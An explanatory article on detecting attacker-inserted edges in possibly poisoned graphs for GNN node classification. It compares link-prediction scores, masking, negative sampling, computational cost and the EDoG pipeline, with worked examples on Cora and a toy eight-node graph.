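# Using link prediction to find and remove suspicious edges in a possibly poisoned graph

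## What the defence does and when it can help

A graph consists of objects, called nodes, and the connections between them, called edges. In a citation network, for example, each node is a research paper, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. Nodes usually have features, such as which words occur in the paper, and some also have a label, such as the paper's subject. In node classification, a model learns from the few labelled nodes and predicts the labels of the others. Much of the research uses Cora, a citation graph with 2,708 papers, 5,429 citations and seven subject classes. In *EDoG*, a paper on detecting edges that an attacker has added, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained their classifier on the labels of 140 Cora papers and had it infer the rest.

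A graph neural network (GNN) makes such predictions by computing a representation of each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. It works in layers. In the graph convolutional network, a widely used design, each layer averages the current representations of a node and its neighbours, multiplies the average by a matrix of learned weights and sets negative entries to zero. Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, give the rule in this form:

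new hᵢ = ReLU( W · mean of hⱼ over node i and its neighbours )

Here hᵢ is the representation of node i, which starts as the node's feature vector. W is the weight matrix, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. After two layers, a node's representation depends on all nodes within two steps of it. The edges therefore determine which nodes' features affect a prediction, so someone who can add edges can change the prediction for a node without changing that node's features.

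As a simple example, suppose that each node carries a single number, and that the model predicts class 1 when the average over a node and its neighbours is positive and class 2 when it is negative. A node with the value 0 has three neighbours with the value 1, so the average is 3/4 and the model predicts class 1. An attacker adds an edge to a node with the value −4, a very typical member of class 2. The average becomes (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 4)/5 = −0.2, and the prediction changes to class 2. If the lowest value of any available class 2 node had been −2, the attacker would have needed edges to two nodes with that value.

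### Attacks on the graph

The flip above is an example of evasion, in which the attacker alters only the input of a trained model and the weights don't change. In poisoning, the attacker alters the data before training, so the model learns its weights from a graph that already contains the inserted edges, and the damage can reach nodes far from any of them. *GANI* (2022), a paper on attacks that add new nodes, describes poisoning as more realistic but also harder for the attacker, because the model retrains after the change.

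The most important factor for a defender who inspects edges is whether a clean copy of the graph exists. Under evasion, the defender may still have the graph from training time, but under poisoning there is usually no clean copy. Xu and colleagues study evasion but give their defender only the altered graph, so their results on finding suspicious edges should carry over to poisoning reasonably well. Their results are less informative about how a model trained on the altered graph would behave.

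Attacks also differ in aim. An attacker may try to change the prediction for one chosen node (a targeted attack) or to lower accuracy across all nodes (a graph-wide attack). Two attacks, one of each kind, appear throughout the literature.

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner et al., 2018) introduced Nettack, which changes edges and features so that the model misclassifies one chosen node. According to the survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018), Nettack's constraints preserve overall characteristics of the data, such as the distribution of node degrees (the number of edges each node has). Xu and colleagues set Nettack's budget to the target node's degree, so a paper with four citations can receive at most four inserted edges.

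*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, a graph-wide poisoning attack. It estimates how much each possible edge change would raise the model's error after training, makes the most damaging change, and repeats this until it reaches a budget set as a share of the original edges, often 5% or 10%.

An attacker can do harm by changing only a small share of a graph's edges. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that in 2019 Metattack pushed the misclassification rate above 30% on Citeseer, another citation graph, by changing 5% of the edges. Neither attack is new, but researchers still use them. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) includes Nettack among its test attacks.

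### Scoring edges that already exist

Link prediction is the task of estimating whether an edge belongs between two nodes. In *The Link-Prediction Problem for Social Networks*, Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2007) define it as predicting which new interactions among members of a social network are likely in the near future, given a snapshot of the network. Getoor and Diehl's survey, *Link Mining*, defines it more broadly as predicting whether a link exists between two objects from their attributes and other observed links. Under either definition, a link predictor gives a pair of nodes an edge score, which is low if an edge between them is implausible.

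The defence uses the link predictor to give each existing edge (u, v) a score s(u, v), and flags every edge that scores below a threshold t. It can then delete the flagged edges, reduce their weight, or put them at the top of a list for a person to check.

Most of the benchmark graphs show homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a class or similar features, and a predictor that has learned this tendency will give a low score to an edge between two unlike nodes. Inserted edges should therefore score low, since attackers favour connecting unlike nodes; a neighbour of the same class would only reinforce the correct prediction. *DeepRobust* (2020), the paper for a software library of attacks and defences, lists this preference as one of two observations behind edge filtering. The other is that attackers prefer adding edges to removing them. *Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022) treats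 both as generally accepted. In an example from *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019), the target node shared at least some features with every neighbour before the attack. Afterwards it had several neighbours with which it shared none, and the attack had added all of those edges.

That example covers one target node in one graph, and an attacker who knows about the filter can choose edges that look more plausible. In a graph with little homophily, dissimilar neighbours are normal, so a score based on similarity alone is much less useful for identifying suspicious edges.

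### Why inserted edges are the main target

Zhu, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *FocusedCleaner*, counted the edges Metattack adds and removes when it is free to do either. On Cora, with a 10% budget of 506 changes, it added 495 edges and removed 11.

They then removed the inserted edges one at a time and measured the GNN's accuracy after each removal, averaging over five runs. Accuracy rose until it reached, with slight deviations, the level of a GNN trained on the clean graph. No real defender could repeat this experiment, since it requires knowing which edges the attacker inserted, but it gives an upper limit on what detecting them can achieve. On this graph and against this attack, a perfect detector of inserted edges would recover almost all the lost accuracy, even if it ignored the deletions.

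Zhu and colleagues also tested imperfect cleaning. They removed a fixed number of edges and varied how many of those were inserted rather than normal. Accuracy rose with the share of correct removals, so a detector can be useful without being perfect.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) also reported that attacks mostly added edges. It examined the strongest attacks found against a range of models and defences, including attacks designed with knowledge of the defence in use, and the pattern held for every model.

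The averaging step helps to explain why. In the example with the three neighbours, deleting one leaves an average of 2/3, and deleting all three leaves 0. No deletion can push that node into class 2, because deletion only removes support for the correct class, while an inserted edge adds evidence for the wrong one. If a node's neighbours already disagree, however, a deletion can change the predicted class. Xu and colleagues add the practical reason that an author can cite any paper but cannot delete other people's citations. They also found that insertion attacks succeeded more often than deletion attacks.

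This shrinks the defender's search. Cora has about 3.7 million possible pairs of nodes but only 5,429 edges, and a defence that looks only for insertions can ignore every pair without an edge. Zhu and colleagues tested this restriction on GASOLINE, an existing method that rewires a graph to improve classification. They measured the overlap between the edges it removed and the edges the attacker had inserted, dividing the number of edges in both sets by the number in either. When GASOLINE could both add and delete edges on a Cora graph poisoned by Metattack, the overlap was zero and the GNN reached 62.3% accuracy. When it could only delete edges, the overlap rose to 27.7% and accuracy to 74.1%. These results support searching only existing edges, but they do not measure the link-prediction defence itself, because GASOLINE is not a link predictor.

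### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than GNNs and began as a way around a weakness of link prediction. In *The Case For Anomalous Link Discovery*, Rattigan and Jensen (2005) attributed the poor performance of many link predictors to the extreme imbalance between node pairs with an edge and those without one. Getoor and Diehl also note in their survey that the prior probability of a link is usually tiny, which makes it hard to evaluate a model and quantify its confidence.

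In Cora, only about one pair of nodes in 675 has an edge. A predictor that recognised every true edge and wrongly accepted just 1% of the unlinked pairs would still propose some 36,600 false edges alongside the 5,429 true ones, so about seven in eight of its proposals would be wrong. Published comparisons show the same gap between ranking pairs well and predicting edges well. *Evaluating Link Prediction Accuracy on Dynamic Networks with Added and Removed Edges* (2016) reports a predictor that ranked a random linked pair above a random unlinked pair about 88% of the time. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 0.077 out of a possible 1.

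Rattigan and Jensen proposed a different task, anomalous link discovery, which means looking for odd links among the existing ones and ignoring the millions of unconnected pairs. They argued that simple structural models could do this quite well, even though they were too weak to find new links. Getoor and Diehl note in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Link Mining* that the demonstration was qualitative, so it gives a reason to try the method but no detection rate. The method's best-known find was an error in DBLP, a database of computer science publications. Guns reports in *Generalizing link prediction* that the database had merged two authors with the same name into one.

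How far the argument helps against an attacker depends on the attacker's budget. In Zhu and colleagues' Metattack run, roughly one edge in eleven was an insertion, a far milder imbalance than one in 675. With Nettack, four inserted edges on Cora are about one edge in 1,360, a worse imbalance than in ordinary link prediction. False alarms still do limited damage, because wrongly flagging 1% of the genuine edges means losing 54 edges rather than tens of thousands, but most flagged edges would still be genuine.

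In *When Recommendation Goes Wrong*, Perozzi, Schueppert and colleagues (2016) added a second check to Google's Related Places Graph, which linked geographic places for recommendations and served hundreds of millions of queries a day. They scored each recommended link by how well it fitted the surrounding graph and by how the two places were related in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about entities. They then asked human judges to rate the links. They report that, for unpopular places, their models predicted which recommendations users would consider poor with up to 42% higher mean precision than the live system, a gain of 29 points. The structural and semantic evidence captured different aspects of the judges' opinions. *Generic Anomalous Vertices Detection Utilizing a Link Prediction Algorithm* (2016) used a link predictor to find anomalous nodes rather than edges.

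Neither the database nor the recommendation system involved an attacker trying to mislead a model. In 2018, Xu and colleagues appear to have been the first to use the idea against attacks on GNNs; *EDoG* is the full version of that work. Zügner and Günnemann distinguish attacks from outliers, which occur naturally in graphs, whereas an attacker makes changes on purpose and often designs them to go unnoticed. A citation from a biology paper to a statistics paper may be odd but genuine. Rattigan and Jensen wanted to find links like that, but for someone cleaning a poisoned graph, such a link is a false alarm, and deleting it removes real information.

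### What the method cannot see

The defence cannot find deleted edges, because it only checks edges that are still in the graph. In principle, the same predictor could search for high-scoring pairs of nodes with no edge between them, which Guns calls anomalous gaps. He knew of no studies that had tried this, and suggested the reason is that most pairs in a social network have no link. Searching for gaps would also mean scoring the millions of unlinked pairs that anomalous link discovery was meant to avoid. The omission matters little against an attack like Metattack on Cora, where 11 of the 506 changes were deletions, but the defence would find nothing if the attacker could only delete edges.

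The defence also misses changed features. If an attacker rewrites the words attached to a paper and leaves its citations alone, every edge is still genuine, so there are no false edges to find. The defence could even make things worse, because a predictor that compares features may flag the altered paper's genuine edges. Removing them would cut the paper off from evidence that could correct its prediction. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier findings that changes to the structure do more harm than changes to the features, which makes this less worrying, though Nettack can use both.

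Attackers can also poison the labels used for training, and edge scores are close to useless against this. Bissessur and colleagues study attackers who flip a small number of training labels and let the GNN spread the error from node to node. The attacks they test change no edges and do not significantly alter the graph's homophily. Their detector assumes the edges are correct and looks for nodes whose labels disagree with their neighbourhood. Link prediction finds edges that disagree with the nodes, which it assumes are correct, so a defender who suspects both kinds of tampering cannot rely on either assumption.

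## Scoring the edges that are already in the graph

Edge scores fall into four types. Neighbourhood scores count the neighbours two nodes share or the paths between them. Feature scores compare the nodes' features. Block models sort the nodes into groups and estimate how densely each pair of groups connects. GNN scores come from a model trained to tell edges from unconnected pairs.

A graph of eight nodes is enough to compare ways of scoring edges. Nodes A, B, C and D all connect to one another, and so do E, F, G and H. A genuine edge, D–E, joins the two groups. An attacker then adds a second edge between them, A–H, which brings the total to 14. An ideal score would rank A–H below the other 13.

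### Shared neighbours and paths

Two connected nodes often have other neighbours in common, as friends tend to have mutual friends. Hajibagheri et al. (2016), in *Leveraging Network Dynamics for Improved Link Prediction*, list three scores built on this idea. Here N(u) is the set of u's neighbours and k(z) is the degree of node z:

Common neighbours(u, v) = |N(u) ∩ N(v)|

Jaccard(u, v) = |N(u) ∩ N(v)| / |N(u) ∪ N(v)|

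Adamic–Adar(u, v) = sum of 1 / log k(z) over every z in N(u) ∩ N(v)

Jaccard divides the number of common neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours the two nodes have between them, so a pair doesn't score highly just because its nodes have many neighbours. Adamic–Adar gives more weight to common neighbours with few connections. The intuition, according to *Network-based link prediction of scientific concepts* (2022), is that such neighbours are more specific to the pair.

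A and B have two common neighbours, C (degree 3) and D (degree 4), so their Adamic–Adar score is 1/ln 3 + 1/ln 4, or about 1.63. Every other edge inside a group also has two common neighbours. D–E and A–H have none, so all three scores are 0 for both. The scores therefore flag the genuine bridge as well as the inserted edge.

*Predicting Missing Links via Local Information* (Zhou, Lü and Zhang, 2009) compared nine local scores on six networks. Common neighbours performed best overall and Adamic–Adar second, but many pairs of nodes had tied scores. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 methods on 90 graphs. A graph convolutional network ranked second after the paper corrected an advantage that the usual test gives to high-degree nodes. Both papers measured how well a score finds missing edges, so they are only indirect evidence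 about finding inserted ones.

In sparse graphs, a Jaccard score of zero is weak evidence that an edge is fake. In *FakeEdge*, Dong, Tian and colleagues (2022) found that Jaccard ranked a held-out edge above an unconnected pair about 72% of the time on Cora, 58% on a power grid and 56% on a network of internet routers, compared with 50% by chance. In graphs like the last two, a defender who flagged every edge whose endpoints share no neighbours would flag a great many genuine edges.

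The Katz index also counts longer routes:

Katz(u, v) = β · p₁ + β² · p₂ + β³ · p₃ + …

Here pₗ is the number of routes of length l between u and v, including routes that revisit a node, and β is a small constant that gives longer routes less weight. *Understanding the network formation pattern for better link prediction* (2021) gives the sum for all pairs as (I − βM)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix and M is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each connected pair and a 0 otherwise. The sum converges if β is less than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of M.

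### Hiding the edge that is being scored

With β = 0.1, the Katz score is 0.132 for A–B and 0.111 for each cross edge. The gap is small because an edge is a route of length 1 between its ends, so it adds 0.1 to its own score. The edge also appears inside longer routes. *A Community-Enhanced Graph Representation Model for Link Prediction* (2025) notes that a three-step route may be a two-step route plus the direct link.

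The remedy is masking, which means hiding each edge from the link predictor while scoring it. The defender removes A–B, computes its score from the other 13 edges, puts it back and moves on to the next edge. With masking, the Katz score of A–B is 0.024 and that of each cross edge is 0.0017. A–B therefore scores 14 times as high as a cross edge, compared with 1.2 times without masking.

The cross edges score above zero because each provides a detour when the other is hidden. Hiding A–H leaves the route A–D–E–H, and hiding D–E leaves D–A–H–E. Without the attack, hiding D–E would have cut the graph in two and given the bridge a Katz score of 0, so the insertion makes the genuine bridge look slightly more plausible.

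Common neighbours and Adamic–Adar don't need masking because, as Dong and colleagues explain, they don't depend on whether the two nodes are connected. Jaccard does. The edge A–B lowers its own Jaccard score because it makes A and B neighbours of each other, which enlarges the union of their neighbour sets but not the overlap. Jaccard gives A–B 2/5 without masking and 2/3 with it.

### Block models and link reliability

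A stochastic block model divides the nodes into groups and assumes that the probability of an edge depends only on which groups its two ends belong to. It can describe groups whose nodes connect mainly to another group just as well as groups whose nodes connect mainly to each other, so it suits some graphs with heterophily, where connected nodes tend to differ.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2009), in *Missing and spurious interactions and the reconstruction of complex networks*, used such models to estimate the probability that an observed link truly exists, which they call its link reliability. For a single partition of the nodes into groups, the estimate is

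(l + 1) / (r + 2)

where l is the number of edges between the two groups concerned and r is the number of possible edges between them. For two nodes in the same group, l and r count the edges inside that group. The added 1 and 2 come from assuming beforehand that every connection probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. They keep the estimate away from exactly 0 or 1 when there are few possible edges.

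In the example, the obvious partition puts A, B, C and D in one group and the rest in the other. Each group has all 6 of its possible edges, so an edge within a group scores 7/8. The graph has 2 of the 16 possible edges between the groups, so D–E and A–H each score 3/18, or about 0.17.

Since nobody knows the right partition, the full score averages over all of them:

R(u, v) = (1/Z) · sum over partitions P of [(l + 1) / (r + 2)] · exp(−H(P))

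H(P) = sum over pairs of groups of [ln(r + 1) + ln C(r, l)]

The sum in H(P) includes each group paired with itself, and Z is the sum of all the weights exp(−H(P)). C(r, l) is the number of ways to place l edges among r possible positions. It equals 1 when two groups have every possible edge between them or none, and it is largest when they have half. Partitions that divide the graph into clearly dense and empty blocks therefore get the most weight.

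The two-group partition has about 11,600 times the weight of the partition that puts all eight nodes in one group, but it isn't the only one that matters. Putting A and D in their own group gives a partition with nearly a third of the two-group partition's weight. Both cross edges then run between {A, D} and {E, F, G, H}. These groups have 2 of 8 possible edges between them, so each cross edge scores 3/10.

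Eight nodes have 4,140 possible partitions and fifteen have more than a billion, so Guimerà and Sales-Pardo sample partitions with the Metropolis algorithm. The algorithm picks a node at random and proposes moving it to a random group. It accepts the move if H falls or stays the same, and accepts it with probability exp(−d) if H rises by d. After a settling-in period, it keeps 10,000 partitions, separated by enough moves to be reasonably independent. High-weight partitions turn up more often, so a plain average of (l + 1)/(r + 2) over the sample estimates R.

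Guimerà and Sales-Pardo tested the score on five networks, which they treated as free of errors: friendships in a karate club, associations among 62 dolphins, air routes in Eastern Europe, the neurons of a nematode worm and the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*. They added random edges to each and measured how often an added edge ranked below a genuine one. They also removed edges and tried to recover them. On four of the five, their score consistently beat both common neighbours and a model based on a hierarchy of groups. Common neighbours and similar local scores worked well on some networks and very poorly on others.

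Coolidge, Simon and Shasha (2016), in *Detecting Missing and Spurious Edges in Large, Dense Networks Using Parallel Computing*, rewrote the program and obtained roughly the same accuracy on the karate club and the air routes.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also tested the score on real measurement errors, in a network of interactions between 991 yeast proteins. In the underlying experiments, researchers used one protein as bait and recorded which others it caught. For proteins used as bait exactly once, each interaction had two chances to appear, once with each protein as the bait. Both experiments found 867 of the interactions, and only one of the two found the other 3,113. The network recorded both kinds in the same way, so the score could not use this difference. Of the 100 interactions scored as least reliable, 5 had been found in both experiments, compared with 65 of the 100 scored as most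 reliable. A random selection of 100 would have contained about 22.

An interaction that appeared only once isn't necessarily false, but this is still good evidence that structure alone can identify doubtful edges. It is much weaker evidence about attacks, because the errors in the five-network tests were random and those in the yeast data came from laboratory work, so neither were chosen to mislead a model. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo suggest handling systematic errors with a separate model of how they arise, which a defender could only build with some idea of the attack. The closest later result covered here on deliberately inserted edges is from Xu and colleagues in 2022. Their detection pipeline, which relies heavily on GNN scores, reached an AUC above 0.8 against four kinds of attack.

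The formula also counts the edge being scored. Hiding a cross edge would lower its two-group score from 3/18 to 2/18, and hiding an edge within a group would lower its score from 7/8 to 6/8. The effect is strongest when the groups are very small. If every node has its own group, each edge scores 2/3 and each unconnected pair scores 1/3, based only on whether the pair is connected.

### What structure can't separate

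None of these scores has distinguished the bridge from the insertion:

| Score | A–B (within a group) | D–E (genuine bridge) | A–H (inserted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard, with masking | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Adamic–Adar | 1.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Katz, without masking | 0.132 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Katz, with masking | 0.024 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| Block model, two groups, without masking | 0.875 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

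A more sophisticated structural score wouldn't help. If A swaps places with D, and E with H, the bridge D–E and the edge A–H trade places, and all the other edges stay within their groups, so the graph is exactly the same as before. A score that depends only on the pattern of edges must therefore give D–E and A–H the same value. It can flag both or neither, and flagging both removes the only genuine connection between the groups.

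That connection may be especially valuable. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo argue that a real link with very low reliability is rare among otherwise similar nodes, so it probably has a very specific function and is therefore important.

Structural scores can also rank an inserted edge as high as a genuine one. Suppose the attacker may add as many edges as A originally had, which was three, and connects A to F, G and H. Each inserted edge then has two common neighbours (F and G in the case of A–H), and A–B still has two. Xu and colleagues use the term "collective power of malicious edges" for the way several insertions at one node make one another look legitimate.

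They address this with a separate outlier detector, which uses the classes that a GNN predicts for the nodes around each edge. Its inputs include the number of different classes among each endpoint's neighbours and how often the two most common classes occur. Most nodes have neighbours that belong largely to a single class, but an attacked node's neighbours may be split evenly between two.

### Adding node features

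Features can break the tie between the bridge and the insertion. Suppose that the nodes are papers, each described by three words:

- A: neuron, cortex, synapse
- D: neuron, network, learning
- E: network, learning, gradient
- H: gradient, kernel, optimiser

D and E share two of the four distinct words they have between them, so their Jaccard similarity, now computed on words rather than neighbours, is 1/2. A and H share none and score 0. Another common choice is cosine similarity:

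cosine(u, v) = (xᵤ · xᵥ) / (‖xᵤ‖ ‖xᵥ‖)

where xᵤ is the feature vector of u and ‖xᵤ‖ is its length. It gives D–E 2/3 and A–H 0. Either score would flag the insertion and keep the bridge. Feature similarity is the basis of two well-known defences, GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard. It needs no masking as long as it uses the original features, since an edge doesn't change the words in a paper.

The result depends on the bridge joining two papers with related content. If D and E had no words in common, both cross edges would score 0 again. Feature similarity also ignores useful structural evidence, such as the two common neighbours of A and B, so it makes sense to combine both kinds of evidence. As a baseline, Xu and colleagues use a version of anomalous link discovery that computes five inputs for each pair of nodes: the similarity of their neighbours, the number of common neighbours, the distance between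 the nodes, the product of their degrees and the similarity of their features. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each input.

### Scores from a graph neural network

A GNN combines features and structure without a hand-picked list of inputs. The usual design has two parts. An encoder, such as a two-layer graph convolutional network, computes a representation zᵤ for each node, and a decoder turns two representations into a score. *Diffusing to the Top* (2024) uses an inner product for this, while Xu and colleagues use a bilinear form:

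Inner product: s(u, v) = σ(zᵤ · zᵥ)

Bilinear: s(u, v) = σ(zᵤᵀ W zᵥ)

The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and W is a matrix of learned weights. The inner product is high when two representations point in the same direction, so a decoder that uses it gives higher scores to edges between nodes with similar representations. A bilinear decoder can learn other patterns, such as nodes of one kind tending to connect to nodes of another. Xu and colleagues add their bilinear score to the five inputs of the baseline and train everything together.

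Training treats existing edges as positive examples and a random sample of unconnected pairs as negative ones. It adjusts the weights to minimise the cross-entropy:

Loss = − sum over edges of log s(u, v) − sum over sampled non-edges of log(1 − s(u, v))

The loss is small when edges score near 1 and non-edges near 0. In a poisoned graph, the positive examples include the attacker's insertions.

Without features, a GNN can do worse than a count of common neighbours. A, D, E and H occupy interchangeable positions in the example, so a GNN that starts from identical features gives them identical representations. Without masking, it therefore gives the edges A–D, D–E and A–H the same score as A–E, which is not an edge. Counting common neighbours separates A–D from the two cross edges. Dong and colleagues describe the general problem and show that adding or removing the edge under examination can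 break such ties.

#### Masking in a GNN

Masking matters more for a GNN because each end of an edge passes its features to the other, which can make the two ends look more alike. For example, nodes in the first group could have the feature 1 and nodes in the second group −1, with a one-layer encoder that averages each node with its neighbours. With A–H in place, A's representation is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/5 = 0.6 and H's is −0.6. Their product is −0.36, which the sigmoid converts to a score of 0.41. With A–H hidden, the representations move apart to 1 and −1, and the score falls to 0.27.

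*Pitfalls in Link Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that the effect is greatest at low-degree nodes, where a single edge makes up a large share of the neighbourhood. This matters for Cora, where the average degree is only about 4. The paper also reports that the mistake was easy to make with common software. As of 2023, the widely used library PyTorch Geometric couldn't exclude the target edges when it built small batches for training.

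In 2022, Dong and colleagues trained a graph convolutional network with and without masking, then tested how often it ranked a held-out edge above an unconnected pair. Masking raised this rate from 85% to 92% on Cora, from 77% to 90% on Citeseer and from 61% to 96% on the router network. In 2023, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues reported that their own masking scheme made GNNs up to 15 times more accurate on sparse graphs.

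Masking may improve the detection of inserted edges by a different amount. In ordinary link prediction, the test edges are missing from the graph, so a model trained without masking learns to rely on a clue that is absent at test time. A defender scores edges that are still in the graph, so the clue is present for both inserted and genuine edges. Masking should still help, for the reason shown in the A–H calculation, but these experiments don't measure how much.

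Masking is also a problem at low-degree nodes. If the defender hides a node's only edge, the encoder can use only that node's own features. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Node Duplication Improves Cold-start Link Prediction* that GNNs tend to perform poorly on low-degree nodes even when their overall performance is strong.

Xu and colleagues also describe a generative model with masking built in. It starts with no edges and adds the graph's edges back one at a time in random order. At each step, a graph convolutional network with a bilinear decoder scores the pairs of nodes that are still unconnected. An edge's final score is the average of its scores from the steps before it is added, so the edge is never present when the model scores it.

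#### Choosing the non-edges

Sampling non-edges uniformly, as is usual, teaches the model to favour high-degree nodes. A node with ten edges appears ten times in the list of positive examples, but it is no more likely than any other node to appear in a sampled non-edge. The model can therefore do well by learning only that high-degree nodes tend to have edges, which is not very informative.

Aiyappa and colleagues measured this effect with preferential attachment, a score that multiplies the two nodes' degrees. Across 90 graphs, it ranked a true edge above a sampled non-edge 83% of the time on average and beat half of the 26 methods they tested. If the degrees follow a log-normal distribution with spread σ, their formula for the probability of ranking the true edge higher simplifies to Φ(σ), the probability that a standard normal variable is below σ, which is 84% when σ is 1.

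Aiyappa and colleagues correct this by drawing both ends of each non-edge from a list in which a node of degree k appears k times, so that non-edges involve high-degree nodes as often as edges do. With this correction, the figure for preferential attachment fell to 54%, barely above chance, and the method dropped to last place. They also found that GNNs trained on the corrected sample learned more about which nodes form communities and relied less on degree.

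A defender should correct for this because inserted edges raise the degrees of the nodes they connect. In the eight-node example with masking, preferential attachment gives A–H a score of 3 × 3 = 9, A–B 3 × 2 = 6 and B–C 2 × 2 = 4. The inserted edge, A–H, ties for the highest score in the graph. A GNN that had learned mostly about degree would make the same mistake and flag genuine edges between low-degree nodes instead.

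### The cost on large graphs

Feature similarity takes the least computation of the scores, with one comparison of two vectors per edge. Neighbourhood overlap also takes little, since it compares only two lists of neighbours, although the lists can be long for nodes with many connections. Both scale to large graphs because the defender scores only existing edges.

The closed form of the Katz index takes much more computation because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every node. A standard method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. This is manageable for the 2,708 papers in Cora, but for a million nodes the result would have a trillion entries and take up about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. Stopping the sum after routes of length 3 avoids the inversion and makes the calculation local.

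Once the Katz inverse has been computed, masking an edge takes little extra computation. Let a and b be the inverse's diagonal entries for u and v, and let c be its entry for the pair. With Δ = ab − c² and d = c/Δ − β, the masked score is d / (ab/Δ² − d²), so the defender can score every edge without inverting the matrix again.

The block model is the slowest of the four families in practice. In 2009, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo expected that, with enough computers in parallel, it could handle networks of probably up to millions of nodes relatively quickly. But in 2016, Coolidge and colleagues reported that the settling-in period alone took an average of 0.6 seconds on one processor for the karate club's 34 nodes and 21 seconds for a 133-node air network. They estimated that the earlier program would take days or weeks on a dense network of a few thousand nodes, and that their version could be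 10 to 20 times faster with 100 processors. These figures are for scoring without masking; hiding each edge in turn would also change the weights of the partitions.

A GNN takes time to train, but afterwards one pass of the encoder gives representations for all the nodes, and each edge needs only a quick decoder calculation. Masking an edge changes the representations, so an exact version would rerun the encoder for every edge, which means 5,429 times for Cora. Some models instead run a GNN on a small subgraph around each edge. This makes masking simple, and Zhu, Zhou and colleagues say that such models predict more accurately, but encoder–decoder models are typically orders of magnitude faster.

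Hiding edges in batches is a practical compromise. *Refined Edge Usage of Graph Neural Networks for Edge Prediction* (2022) splits the training edges into some that carry messages between nodes and others that the model predicts. *Neural Common Neighbor with Completion for Link Prediction* (2023) similarly removes all the target links before a single pass of the encoder. A defender could divide Cora's edges into ten batches, then hide each batch in turn and score its edges, which would take ten passes in total.

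However, each batch also hides edges that support one another. If D–E and A–H fall into the same batch, no route remains between the two groups. If A–C and B–C are hidden along with A–B, the pair A–B loses one of its two common neighbours. Smaller batches reduce the problem but need more passes. During training, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues reduce it by hiding only the target edges that touch a low-degree node, where an edge has the most influence on its own score. On a large citation graph, their scheme took 2 hours per pass through the training data, compared with 20 hours for the method of Dong and colleagues.

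## Training the scorer on a graph that may be poisoned

A defender against poisoning has only the suspect graph, so any trained link predictor has to learn from it. Training then treats every inserted edge as a positive example, meaning an example of a plausible edge. The method is therefore circular, because the defender needs a good predictor to find the inserted edges but has to remove them to train a good predictor.

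How much damage this does depends on which pairs the model can tell apart. Suppose that it can't distinguish between pairs of a certain kind, such as papers on different subjects with no words in common, and has to give them all the same score s. If P of these pairs are positive examples and N are sampled non-edges, they add this to the cross-entropy:

− P log s − N log(1 − s)

The sum is smallest when s = P/(P + N), so the model learns the share of positives among the examples of that kind.

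For example, take a graph with 5,000 genuine edges and 5,000 sampled non-edges, where 500 of the edges and 4,000 of the non-edges join unlike papers. Unlike pairs score 500/4,500, or 0.11, and all other pairs score 4,500/5,500, or 0.82. If an attacker inserts 500 edges between unlike papers, the score for unlike pairs nearly doubles to 1,000/5,000, or 0.20, but the inserted edges still rank far below most genuine edges.

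The ranking can fail if the attacker concentrates on a rare kind of pair. Suppose that one kind accounts for only 10 genuine edges and 100 non-edges, so its pairs score 10/110, or 0.09. If all 500 insertions are of that kind, the score rises to 510/610, or 0.84, which is higher than that of ordinary edges. A very flexible model can even treat each pair as its own kind, memorise an individual insertion and give it a score close to 1.

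### How inserted edges support one another

The eight-node graph from the previous section shows the effect in a block model. With the partition fixed at two groups, the bridge D–E and the inserted edge A–H each scored 3/18, or 0.17. If the attacker inserts seven edges instead of one, they and the bridge fill 8 of the 16 possible positions between the groups, and each scores 9/18, or 0.5. Masking barely helps because it hides one insertion at a time and leaves the other six in place, so the score only falls to 8/18.

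The insertions also make the groups harder to recognise. The two-group partition has about 11,600 times the weight of the partition that puts all eight nodes in one group when there is one insertion, but about 8 times when there are seven. In the single-group partition every edge scores 21/30, so averaging over partitions brings the insertions' scores still closer to those of the genuine edges.

Seven insertions are a lot for a graph with 13 genuine edges, but Nettack can double the number of edges at its target, so the area around one node can look much like this. The one-layer encoder from the previous section shows the effect on a GNN, again with the feature 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The target has the feature 1 and d genuine neighbours like itself, and the attacker connects it to nodes of the other class. With masking and an inner-product decoder, the scores are:

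| Edges at the target | Score of an inserted edge | Score of a genuine edge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 genuine, 1 inserted | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 3 genuine, 3 inserted | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 20 genuine, 20 inserted | 0.49 | 0.50 |

When the attacker inserts as many edges as the target already had, the target's average moves close to 0, and neither class of neighbour looks much more plausible than the other. The small difference that remains shrinks as d grows, so the insertions are hardest to find at high-degree nodes. This calculation involves no training, so clean training data alone would not solve the problem. Insertions can affect both what the model learns and the neighbourhood it uses to score an edge.

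### EDoG, step by step

EDoG, the pipeline by Xu and colleagues, combines several detectors because each fails against different attacks. It works as follows:

1. Train a link predictor on all the edges of the suspect graph and an equal number of unconnected pairs. This is the six-input model described earlier, which adds a GNN score to five simpler measures.
2. Remove the 50% of edges that the link predictor finds most suspicious.
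3. Sample subgraphs from what remains, by taking each node in turn with everything within two steps of it.
4. Train the generative model, which adds edges back one at a time, on these subgraphs. Then use it to score all the edges in the suspect graph, including those removed in step 2.
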